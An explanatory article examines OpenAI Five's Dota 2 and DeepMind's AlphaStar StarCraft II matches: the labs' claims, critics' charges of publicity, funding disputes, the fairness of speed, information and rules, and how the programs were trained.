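# Dota 2 and StarCraft II as "grand challenges" on the road to artificial general intelligence

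## What did OpenAI and DeepMind claim, and why did critics call it publicity?

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind used the competitive video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II as public tests of their AI programs. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, built OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built AlphaStar, which beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018 and reached the game's top league in 2019. Both laboratories described the games as steps toward AI that would be useful well beyond gaming. Some researchers, a few of them writing privately at the time, thought the matches had more to do with publicity.

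Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. OpenAI's and DeepMind's programs both learned largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with numerical rewards for good outcomes. Much of that training was self-play, in which a program played copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did.

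### Why these games, after chess and Go

In Valve's Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a map, each trying to destroy the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, chosen before the game from more than 100. Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is usually played one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (the human Terran, the alien Protoss or the alien Zerg), starts with a few workers, and must run an economy and command an army at the same time.

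By 2017 programs had beaten the best human players of chess and Go. David Churchill, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland who had run a yearly StarCraft AI tournament for a decade, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that StarCraft is "almost like playing chess while playing soccer." He explained that games like chess suit a computer because players take turns, have time to think, and see the whole board, none of which is true of StarCraft.

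OpenAI (2018) compared Dota 2 with chess and Go when it introduced OpenAI Five that June. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, or some 80,000 frames. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions a game, whereas chess usually ends within 40 moves and Go within 150. About 1,000 actions were available at any moment, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Each Dota 2 team also sees only the area around its own units and buildings and has to guess at the rest.

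DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gave a far larger figure for StarCraft II of about 10^26 legal actions at each step. The number is so large because a player can give one command to any group of units and direct it at any point on the map. A player with 80 units can form 2^80 groups, which is about 10^24. Most of these actions hardly differ in effect (an order to move slightly further left counts as a separate action), so the figure describes the space a learning program has to search but overstates the number of real choices a player faces. It also cannot be compared directly with the 1,000 for Dota 2, because each Dota 2 player commands mainly one hero and OpenAI did not count the continuous part of an action, such as the exact spot targeted.

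### Where the "grand challenge" label came from

The "grand challenge" label belonged to StarCraft. In 2009 programmers released the BroodWar API, which let outside programs play the original StarCraft, and regular contests between such programs followed. Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led AlphaStar, was on the Berkeley team that won the first annual competition in 2010, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, reprinted from *Nature*. Most entrants followed hand-written rules, and none came close to professional play. In 2016 and 2017 DeepMind worked with Blizzard on a research toolkit called PySC2, and they released it with a large collection of anonymised human games.

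When DeepMind announced AlphaStar, it wrote that StarCraft had "emerged by consensus" as a "grand challenge" for AI research. David Silver, who co-led the project, used nearly the same words in October.

The contests are good evidence that some researchers took the game seriously for a decade, but weaker evidence of the "consensus" that DeepMind mentioned when announcing its own victory. In the DARPA Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles, a US defence agency set the task and other teams attempted it. DeepMind, by contrast, presented StarCraft II as a challenge, built the winning program and decided when it had won. In October 2019, according to Scientific American, DeepMind considered the challenge complete, although AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player. OpenAI more plainly called mastering a game like Dota 2 a "milestone".

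### The matches

- **10 and 11 August 2017.** OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one-on-one games only. It beat Sumail "SumaiL" Hassan in a private lounge, a result that appears in Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*. The next day it won a best-of-three against Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on the main stage of The International, the game's world championship.
- **5 August 2018.** OpenAI Five, now a full team, won 2–1 against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) counted 100,000 people watching the livestream at once.
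- **22 and 23 August 2018.** OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, 0–1 to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and 0–1 to a side of Chinese stars whom PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* named as Big God. By the estimate in OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.
- **December 2018.** AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. After a further week of training it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a stronger player of the Protoss race, 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind played these games in private and kept the results back for five weeks.
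- **24 January 2019.** DeepMind revealed the ten wins in a broadcast. MaNa then played a newer prototype of AlphaStar live, and won 1–0.
- **13 April 2019.** OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in front of an audience, with a pool of 17 heroes.
- **30 October 2019.** DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It had played anonymously on Blizzard's public server, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents.

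### What the laboratories claimed

Both companies made specific claims about the games themselves. In January 2019, DeepMind called AlphaStar "the first Artificial Intelligence to defeat a top professional player" of StarCraft II. OpenAI (2019) called OpenAI Five "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game". In a second announcement, also named *AlphaStar*, on 30 October 2019, DeepMind called its system "the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport" and added that it had done so "without any game restrictions".

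OpenAI's claimed firsts need qualification. Its 2017 bot had already beaten world champions in one-on-one games, since SumaiL and Dendi had both won The International in earlier years. OpenAI also called the match against OG "the first time an AI has beaten esports pros on livestream", which is true only if one-on-one games do not count and "pros" means an active professional team. The one-on-one bot had beaten Dendi on the main stage, and OpenAI Five had beaten four people with professional experience before 100,000 livestream viewers the August before the OG match.

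Both companies were looser in their claims about general AI. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) presented the one-on-one bot as "a step towards building AI systems which accomplish well-defined goals" in messy situations involving real people. A year later, OpenAI argued that games as complex as Dota 2 and StarCraft begin to resemble the "messiness and continuous nature of the real world", and hoped that systems able to master them "will be highly general". In January 2019, DeepMind described AlphaStar and several other projects as together being "a step forward in our mission to create intelligent systems". None of these statements came with a test that the program could have failed. DeepMind was more careful that October, when it wrote of "strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can scale". This claim is about how general the method is, and a general method can still produce a program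 that plays only one game.

Promises of practical use are easier to check. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would "measure the success of our Dota system in its application to real-world tasks". DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's methods might help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding. It also thought that training agents to expose one another's weaknesses could make AI safer in areas such as energy. Smithsonian Magazine reported that by October the list had grown to include robotics, medicine and self-driving cars.

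Neither laboratory called its program AGI, and the term does not occur in OpenAI's announcements of August 2017, June 2018 and April 2019, or in either of DeepMind's. In private, people at OpenAI did connect the work to AGI. In a June 2017 update to Elon Musk, a co-founder and then OpenAI's main donor, co-founder Ilya Sutskever headed one section "Self play as a key path to AGI"; OpenAI (2024) published the update during a lawsuit that Musk had brought. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that the Dota bots' sharp improvement was making people inside the laboratory worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her note, printed in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, relayed what Sam Altman, another co-founder, had told her. Her account is second-hand, but it suggests that OpenAI's public wording was milder than its private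 expectations.

### What became of the claims in the headlines

The first sentence of OpenAI's 2017 announcement limited its claim to one-on-one matches. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) kept that limit in its headline. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI bots crush the world's best Dota 2 game players* (2017) omitted it, and SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player* mentioned only at the end that playing one-on-one greatly reduces the complexity. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *OpenAI Bot Defeated The World's Best Dota 2 Player* (2017) went furthest, describing "a game-winning system that no human player can beat". But OpenAI had invited visitors at the same tournament to try to beat the bot, and those games exposed its flaws, according to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*.

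On 12 August 2017 Musk tweeted that OpenAI was the "first ever to defeat world's best players in competitive eSports". Like journalists, he didn't mention that the bot had played one-on-one, while a normal Dota 2 game has ten players.

By 2019 the coverage varied in tone. WIN.gg ran the headline *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, presumably as a joke. Scientific American ran a headline about beating top human players, but corrected this to "all but the very best humans" in the line below. The same article described StarCraft II as DeepMind's next benchmark "in the quest for a general AI", a link that DeepMind's own announcement did not state.

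### The charge of publicity

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* six days after DeepMind's October announcement. Chollet (2019) wrote that research "moonshots" promoted as steps toward general intelligence still tested skill at single games "via highly-mediatized confrontations with top human players". As an example of this promotion, he quoted OpenAI's description of OpenAI Five as "a step towards advanced AI systems". He objected that the publicity presented the matches as progress toward generality, when in his view a program's skill at a game is almost no evidence of how general it is.

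Churchill questioned how large the feat was. He had reviewed DeepMind's paper for *Nature* and thought AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program yet, but he told Smithsonian Magazine that it was "essentially beating benchwarmers in the NBA". Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, disagreed. He already considered AlphaStar essentially superhuman at the game, which he had not expected for perhaps another couple of years.

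Microsoft was selling OpenAI computing time at a steep discount, and its executives expressed blunter doubts in emails that Musk's lawsuit made public years later. GeekWire reported that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, suspected the Dota work was "motivated by a need to show how AI can crush humans", in line with Musk's wish to alarm people about AI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind", according to an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Both men were guessing at motives while weighing an expensive request.

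OpenAI's own messages and announcements show that it sought publicity deliberately, at least partly to attract recruits. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the laboratory needed a result within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice. On 13 July 2017 co-founder Greg Brockman reported that he and Musk had agreed to make the Dota announcement around The International, and that Musk had suggested a match against the best player from the winning team. Brockman preferred this to the existing plan, which was to announce a win beforehand and let visitors try the bot at a terminal. In January 2018 he listed "public demonstrations" beside algorithms and safety as work for the software team. After OpenAI Five lost two games in August 2018, OpenAI wrote that the games had been meant "to showcase the capabilities of Five" against the best humans. OpenAI also invited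 readers to apply for jobs in its announcements of 2017, 2018 and 2019.

### The reply

The matches could serve both publicity and research, however, and both laboratories accepted more scrutiny than publicity alone required. DeepMind published its methods in *Nature*. It released replays of all eleven games against TLO and MaNa, including the live game that AlphaStar lost, and later released replays from the public server. It hid AlphaStar's identity on that server so that opponents would play normally. "We wanted this to be like a blind experiment," Silver told *Nature*.

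OpenAI took a comparable risk in August 2018, when it changed OpenAI Five's training less than a week before the program faced stronger opponents at The International. It began retraining the program without a rule that had given each hero its own indestructible courier to deliver items. OpenAI Five lost twice, and OpenAI reported the losses itself. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program for four days to learn whether players could find reliable ways to beat it. It also promised a technical analysis, which it published that December.

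This openness disposes of the suspicion that the results were staged. It does little to answer Chollet, because documenting a win at Dota 2 doesn't show ability at anything else. DeepMind also gave its win more prominence than its loss, reporting the 5–0 win over MaNa in the second paragraph of its January announcement and MaNa's live victory much further down, in a discussion of how the program received its view of the game.

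### Did the wins bring in money?

This question mainly concerns OpenAI, since Alphabet backed DeepMind. Most of the evidence comes from the parties to Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and GeekWire cautioned that the court exhibits it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's case.

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. That was before the first public game, so the money came too early to be a reward for the matches. PC Gamer reported that Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, gave OpenAI more than $20 million, but it did not connect the gift with any match.

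The win over Dendi set off negotiations over creating a for-profit company that could raise far larger sums. That night Musk wrote to his co-founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The talks lasted six weeks and broke down in September 2017, by OpenAI's account because Musk wanted full control. According to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, Brockman said at the trial in 2026 that the win had convinced everyone at OpenAI that computing power was the key resource and that a pure nonprofit could not raise enough to pay for it. OpenAI's published timeline puts that realisation a few months earlier, while the bot was still in training. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

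OpenAI also tried to use the win to get computing power. In June 2017 Musk had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for 10,000 servers for the Dota project, which he saw as a chance for Microsoft to promote its cloud service, Azure. Musk's lawyers later told the court that Nadella agreed to a further discount. Nadella sent congratulations on the day of the Dendi match, and within weeks Altman asked him for much more: about $300 million of computing at list prices, for the five-a-side game. Altman predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a senior Microsoft executive, conceded that the "pop" from Altman and Musk would help Azure, but he estimated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million and called the deal a "non-starter". PC Gamer reported that Altman then offered a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox division, which was interested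 but would not cover the $35–50 million in extra credits OpenAI wanted. OpenAI contracted with Google instead.

Brockman kept using the result to argue for expansion. In January 2018 he told Musk that "Dota and AlphaGo" had validated self-play as a credible path. He named the one-on-one bot and DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as the two major demonstrations of the past five years. Musk was unpersuaded, and resigned as co-chair the next month.

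Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, three months after the win over OG, but the documents suggest reasons other than the match. In an email that June, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, focused on how far the company had fallen behind Google in training models. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI for its work on large language models, the text-generating programs that later led to ChatGPT.

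## Were the matches against humans fair?

A program can't play a real-time video game on quite the same terms as a person, because it exchanges data directly with the game and isn't slowed down by hands or eyes. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) conceded that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches. Critics of both AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota 2 program complained about the rules, the programs' speed, and how much of the game they could see. These complaints matter because OpenAI credited its wins to teamwork and coordination, and DeepMind credited its wins to strategy. If the programs won because they were quicker or better informed, the matches are much weaker evidence of those skills.

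### Dota 2: a smaller game

A Dota 2 player normally chooses from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play only 17, and OG had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also removed three items and a power-up that let a player control several units at once. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this avoided the technical complexity of teaching the program to handle extra units.

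The early restrictions were much tighter. *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (The Register, 2018) reported that in June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes. Neither team could place wards, which let players watch distant parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a reward when killed. OpenAI conceded at the time that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and that the limit on heroes made the game "very different" from the one elite teams play. For the August 2018 match, it lifted both bans and widened the pool to 18 heroes.

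The August match still used indestructible couriers, which OpenAI acknowledged had shaped how its program played. The couriers constantly delivered healing items, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when a player in a normal game would have had to retreat. This is a serious objection to the August win, but it doesn't apply to the match against OG, in which each team had a single courier that its opponents could kill.

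The hero pool remained small, however, which helped the program in the draft, when the teams take turns choosing heroes before a game. Choosing five of the 17 heroes for one team and five of the remaining twelve for the other gives 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 possible match-ups. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning each match-up, then searched the estimates for the best choice at each turn. Irpan (2019) pointed out that a full pool would rule out this brute-force method, and the program would have to learn to draft. With 117 heroes, there are about 2.2 × 10^16 match-ups, more than four billion times as many.

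The draft could largely decide a game. OpenAI reported that in the first game of the August 2018 match, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% after choosing its own heroes, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. In the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for the program. Its estimate fell to 2.9%, and it lost.

Still, drafting can't explain all of OpenAI Five's wins. Berner and colleagues list ten private games against professional teams between October 2018 and February 2019, and the program won every one. Its drafting method gave it no advantage in five of them, because three used line-ups fixed in advance for The International and in the other two both teams played the same heroes.

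OpenAI tried to widen the hero pool after The International, training the program for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. OpenAI reported that with the new heroes the program reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April. The company hadn't had time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking in training, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones.

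Berner and colleagues were more optimistic. Early in training, a program with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than one with 17, so they guessed that 20% more training might be enough to reach a similar level of skill. But they scored all the programs on games that used only five heroes. The test measured how much the additional heroes slowed the learning of those five, and did not measure how well the program played the other 75. The attempt with 25 heroes is better evidence because it tested new heroes at a high level of play, and the program fell short. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 with about a seventh of the game's heroes.

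Hand-written rules also determined which items the program bought, the order in which a hero's abilities improved, which items it kept ready for use, and where the courier went. OpenAI had scripted many more actions at first and gradually handed them to the network. Each transfer took engineering work and could destabilise training, because the network might quickly learn never to use a new action and so never discover when it helped. Berner and colleagues kept the last scripts because they judged the program superhuman already, though they thought it could have played better without them. The scripts probably gave it little unfair advantage, since a fixed list of purchases can't adapt to an opponent, but they mean that the program learned less of its play for itself.

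### Dota 2: reaction time and information

In June 2018 OpenAI Five reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, which OpenAI admitted was faster than humans. A month later OpenAI slowed its reactions to 200 milliseconds and reported no sign that its play had changed. OpenAI gave no win rates, so this was only the developers' impression.

The final program reacted in 217 ms on average. It received new data only every fourth frame, and the game ran for another four frames while it computed a response. It therefore responded five to eight frames after an event, depending on how soon the next update came. At 30 frames a second, that is 167 to 267 ms. OpenAI chose this design partly to bring the program closer to human speed and partly to save computing power.

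Berner and colleagues compare the program's average reaction time of 217 ms with a typical human time of 250 ms, and add that people are probably slower during a real game than in a laboratory. The averages are close, but the program's delay stayed the same however crowded the fight became, while a person has to notice an event before reacting to it. Even so, the final program had lost most of the advantage in reflexes that it had in June 2018.

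OpenAI Five kept a larger advantage in information. It ran a copy of one neural network for each of its five heroes, and at every update each copy received about 16,000 values describing the position, health and other properties of up to 189 units. The data left out anything the game hid from a human team, but a human has to click on units and move around the map to find much of what the program received at once. Some values gave exact measurements of things that players judge by eye, such as the distance to another unit or the time until a projectile would land.

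OpenAI didn't make the program read the screen because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing a picture for every training game would have required many times more computation. Berner and colleagues also note that the data lacked a few small things that humans can see. They "do not believe" that the differences significantly biased the comparison with people, but they offer no measurement to support this. OpenAI's reasons for the design don't show that exact knowledge of every visible unit's health made little difference in a fight between ten heroes.

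### StarCraft II in December 2018: one race, one map, no camera

DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa "without any game restrictions". In the same announcement, it disclosed that the program had learned to play only as Protoss against Protoss, one of StarCraft II's six possible pairings of races, and only on a single map. DeepMind said it had kept to one race to shorten training and make its internal results less variable. As The Escapist objected, AlphaStar's limits also restricted its human opponents. TLO, who played Zerg professionally, had to play Protoss, although he ranked as a Grandmaster with that race. DeepMind's claim of no restrictions is accurate only in the sense that both sides could use the full Protoss game.

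The two players also faced a different agent in every game, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), a study for the research group AI Impacts. Neither could use one game to learn the habits of his next opponent, as a player in an ordinary five-game match can.

In these ten games AlphaStar used the raw interface, which listed every unit on the map that the game didn't hide from it, along with the unit's properties. A human player sees one screenful in detail, plus a small overview map, and must keep deciding where to look. DeepMind answered that AlphaStar had switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like professional players. However, AlphaStar could still see a battle after switching its attention elsewhere, which a human player can't do.

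DeepMind then trained a version with a camera interface, which limited it to about one screen at a time. This version came close to the original on DeepMind's internal ratings, but MaNa beat it in a live match. Korzekwa thought the camera contributed to the loss but couldn't separate its effect from that of training time. The camera version had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's league, agents with seven days of training lost 94% of their games against those with fourteen.

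Vinyals and colleagues later ran a more controlled test, with agents that had learned only by imitating human games. Against the StarCraft II "elite" bot, one of the game's built-in opponents, these agents won 96% of games with the full view and 87% with the camera. The result is limited evidence about play against professionals, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the view made no difference.

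### The dispute over speed

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 ms on average to react. DeepMind concluded from these figures and the camera version's ratings that AlphaStar had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

StarCraft players objected the same day. In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one asked for a count of effective actions instead of "worthless apms". He cited a battle in which AlphaStar controlled Stalkers, a mobile Protoss unit, in three places at once and defeated a mass of Immortals, which would normally beat them. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's APM figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective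 actions were "sometimes higher than both players".

Aleksi Pietikäinen was harsher in an online analysis that Boing Boing quoted. He argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had failed to hold it to human limits, and that DeepMind probably knew this. He said it acted in bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute, each lasting five seconds.

Pietikäinen also guessed at why DeepMind hadn't set a stricter limit. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and humans "spam click", repeating commands that have no effect. If AlphaStar had copied the habit, a strict limit would have left it too few actions to play well, so DeepMind would have had to raise the limit, and AlphaStar could have used the extra actions in battle. Pietikäinen gave no direct evidence that DeepMind knew its claim was wrong, but his measurements don't depend on the guess. Young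 made a milder version of the complaint in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*. He admired the program and accepted the unequal conditions, but objected to how DeepMind described them.

To measure the difference, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 15 replays of tournament games featuring them. For each player he recorded the highest APM over five seconds, noted whether the player was fighting at the time, and added more samples from combat. He also examined about ten peaks from each of MaNa's five defeats.

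The second of those games shows why averages mislead. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270, and MaNa also had the higher five-second peak, 615 to 495. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably won it the game, as it moved units into position, picked out vulnerable targets and used special abilities.

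Across the tournament replays, professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat. In combat they usually peaked at about 200 to 350 APM, or 17 to 29 commands in five seconds. A few peaks were higher, but Korzekwa couldn't confidently put any above 450 once he allowed for wasted clicks and orders to buildings. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 APM or higher, or about 41 commands in five seconds with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had "substantially influenced" the match and had probably decided it.

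He acknowledged that he wasn't an expert player, that he judged for himself what counted as combat, and that his software could misplace events by a few seconds. These weaknesses might shift the human range somewhat, but the gap is wide, and DeepMind's own clarification supports the same conclusion.

In reply, a former semi-professional who had ranked as a Grandmaster argued that the debate misunderstood skill at StarCraft. He said MaNa's key-flicking proved that his fingers could move at 600 APM, but working out what to do slowed him in battle. Because a beginner needs seconds to choose a move and a professional needs milliseconds, he considered fast thinking to be the skill itself, and said AlphaStar had more of it. He compared the matches to speed chess against AlphaZero, which a human would lose however fast he could move the pieces.

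This is a good answer to the claim that AlphaStar won by clicking alone, but it doesn't account for aim. Switching quickly between two keys is much easier than clicking on a succession of moving units with a mouse, and AlphaStar had no mouse to move. The argument also doesn't support DeepMind's conclusion. If AlphaStar won through rapid calculation in battle, the games are weaker evidence of long-term planning, which was one of the main reasons for choosing StarCraft.

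A stronger reply, which Vinyals and colleagues make, is that earlier StarCraft bots issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, or watched the whole map at once, and still couldn't beat even strong amateurs. Speed alone therefore wasn't enough to beat a professional. AlphaStar also had to build an economy and an army that could compete with MaNa's, and it did. The December games don't show whether it could have beaten him at human speed.

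### StarCraft II in October 2019: what DeepMind fixed

Before AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public server, DeepMind revised the conditions with advice from professional players and Blizzard staff. The new version played as and against all three races, which addressed the main objection to the rules. It used only four of the seven maps then in rotation, but human players could also limit their choice to four.

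AlphaStar also had to use a camera. Moving the camera counted as an action, and some information about enemy units outside its view was hidden. AlphaStar could still select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and it could aim more accurately at places outside the view, though less accurately at places inside it. Vinyals and colleagues thought that it made little use of these abilities because its training kept it close to human habits.

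Reaction time was no longer much of a problem. AlphaStar took about 110 ms to process an observation and act, but it also set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 ms later. An event at a random moment would therefore go unobserved for at least 185 ms on average, making the typical delay roughly 300 ms or more. AlphaStar could still react faster than a human when an event happened just before an observation.

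The new speed limit was looser than it sounds. DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. But one of these actions could combine selecting units, choosing a command and picking a target, and the game could count that as three. The cap therefore allowed 22 × 3 = 66 counted actions in five seconds, a rate of 792 APM. Camera movements used up part of the allowance without adding to the game's count, so real bursts were usually lower. Vinyals and colleagues published the game's own figures for effective actions per minute:

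| Race | AlphaStar: average | AlphaStar: top 0.1% begins at | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: average | Humans: top 0.1% begins at | Humans: maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terran | 183 | 487 | 571 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 503 | 587 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 655 | 823 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's highest Zerg figure slightly exceeds 792, so the sum is only an approximate limit, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between the two measures is difficult. Humans had the faster bursts on these figures, though nobody makes 4,166 separate decisions a minute. Korzekwa had already described how a Zerg player can hold down one key to turn a whole group of larvae into soldiers, which the game records as a rapid series of commands. Like the January averages, the comparison mixes such commands with precise control in battle, and the paper gives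 no separate figures for combat.

Other evidence suggests that the new AlphaStar relied less on bursts. Korzekwa looked briefly at public games from accounts that players believed to be AlphaStar, and found peaks of only about 380 APM, none of them in combat. Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps. Halving the cap, which by the same calculation would allow at most 396 APM, lowered an agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, perhaps because the agent spent more of its training refining battle tactics and less developing varied strategies. These experiments were shorter and used one race, one map and other programs as opponents, but they suggest that DeepMind could have set a limit close to what professionals manage in combat, and answered most of the remaining complaint about speed, without making the agent much weaker.

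TLO, who had lost to the December version, said the new one felt "very fair". He said its control was excellent and precise but within what a human could theoretically achieve, and that with the camera it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. He had helped DeepMind set the limits and was a co-author of the paper, so his opinion was informed but not independent. MaNa, whom DeepMind also quoted, said the limits made for "compelling games".

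DeepMind did little to reduce AlphaStar's advantage in finding and selecting units. AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of a picture and selected its targets from that list, so it could choose the wrong unit but could not misclick. A professional has to find the right unit in a crowded battle and click on it before it moves, and sometimes misses.

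## How was the skill learned, what did it cost, and how robust was it?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both learned largely by playing other programs. OpenAI gave its program no human games to copy and rewarded it for many small achievements on the way to a win. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate nearly a million human games, then rewarded it mainly for winning.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI began the training run on 30 June 2018 and ran Dota 2 games on tens of thousands of processors for most of the next ten months. The newest version of the program played itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues included old versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program trained only against its latest version forgets how to play against other opponents. Whenever the current version beat an old one, that old version became less likely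 to be chosen again, so the program more often faced old versions that could still beat it.

A Dota 2 game involves about 20,000 decisions, and it is hard to tell from a win at the end which of them helped. OpenAI therefore added shaped rewards, which are points for things that good players agree are useful. Each hero on the winning side got 5 points. Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base, earned 6, and a hero lost 1 for dying. Gold, experience and health also counted. The system subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's total. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes grow so powerful that late rewards would otherwise outweigh early ones. After half an hour, destroying a barracks earned only 1.3 points.

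OpenAI's staff drew up this list of rewards from their own knowledge of Dota, and it was one of the main ways human expertise entered the training. In a small experiment, they rewarded only wins and losses. The program still learned to consistently beat a hand-written bot that could beat only beginners, but it learned much more slowly than with the full list. Nobody tested whether rewarding only wins and losses would have been enough to reach professional level.

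Rewards for individual heroes can also make bad teammates. OpenAI dealt with this through a setting called "team spirit", written τ. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0 the first hero keeps the whole point. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, so that each hero got a clear signal about its own fighting, and gradually raised it to 1.

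The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. The network gives every available action a probability, and also predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO compares the prediction with what followed an action. If things went better than predicted, it makes the action more probable, and if they went worse, less probable. But any batch of games is a noisy guide, and one large change can wreck skills that took weeks to learn. PPO therefore maximises the average of

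min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is how much better than predicted the result was, and r is now the action's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action with a probability of 10% turned out well, the program gains nothing further from that batch by raising the probability above 12%.

How far ahead the program could learn depended on a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. A reward n steps in the future counts only γ^n as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues turn this into a horizon in game time,

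H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9997, H = 0.133 / 0.0003 ≈ 443 seconds, or about 7.4 minutes. A reward that far away counts for about 37% of its full value. Over the run OpenAI lengthened the horizon from one minute to fourteen. When it took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued the training with horizons of six to twelve minutes, the agent won more often, though with diminishing returns. This is good evidence that the program could learn from consequences many minutes away. It is weaker evidence of planning, since a network can learn that destroying a tower usually pays off without working out how.

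Valve kept changing Dota 2 during these months, and OpenAI kept adding items and actions. Such changes can alter the shape of the network, which usually means starting training again. OpenAI instead used what it called "surgery". When engineers added a new piece of data, for example, they set the strength of its connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first played exactly as before and could then learn whether the data helped. They performed more than twenty successful surgeries, including one in August 2018 that took the network from 44 million adjustable numbers to 157 million. OpenAI even moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

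### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to predict the human's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then refined the network on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Vinyals and colleagues tested agents trained only by this imitation on Blizzard's public server, where the agents' average rating was higher than that of 84% of players.

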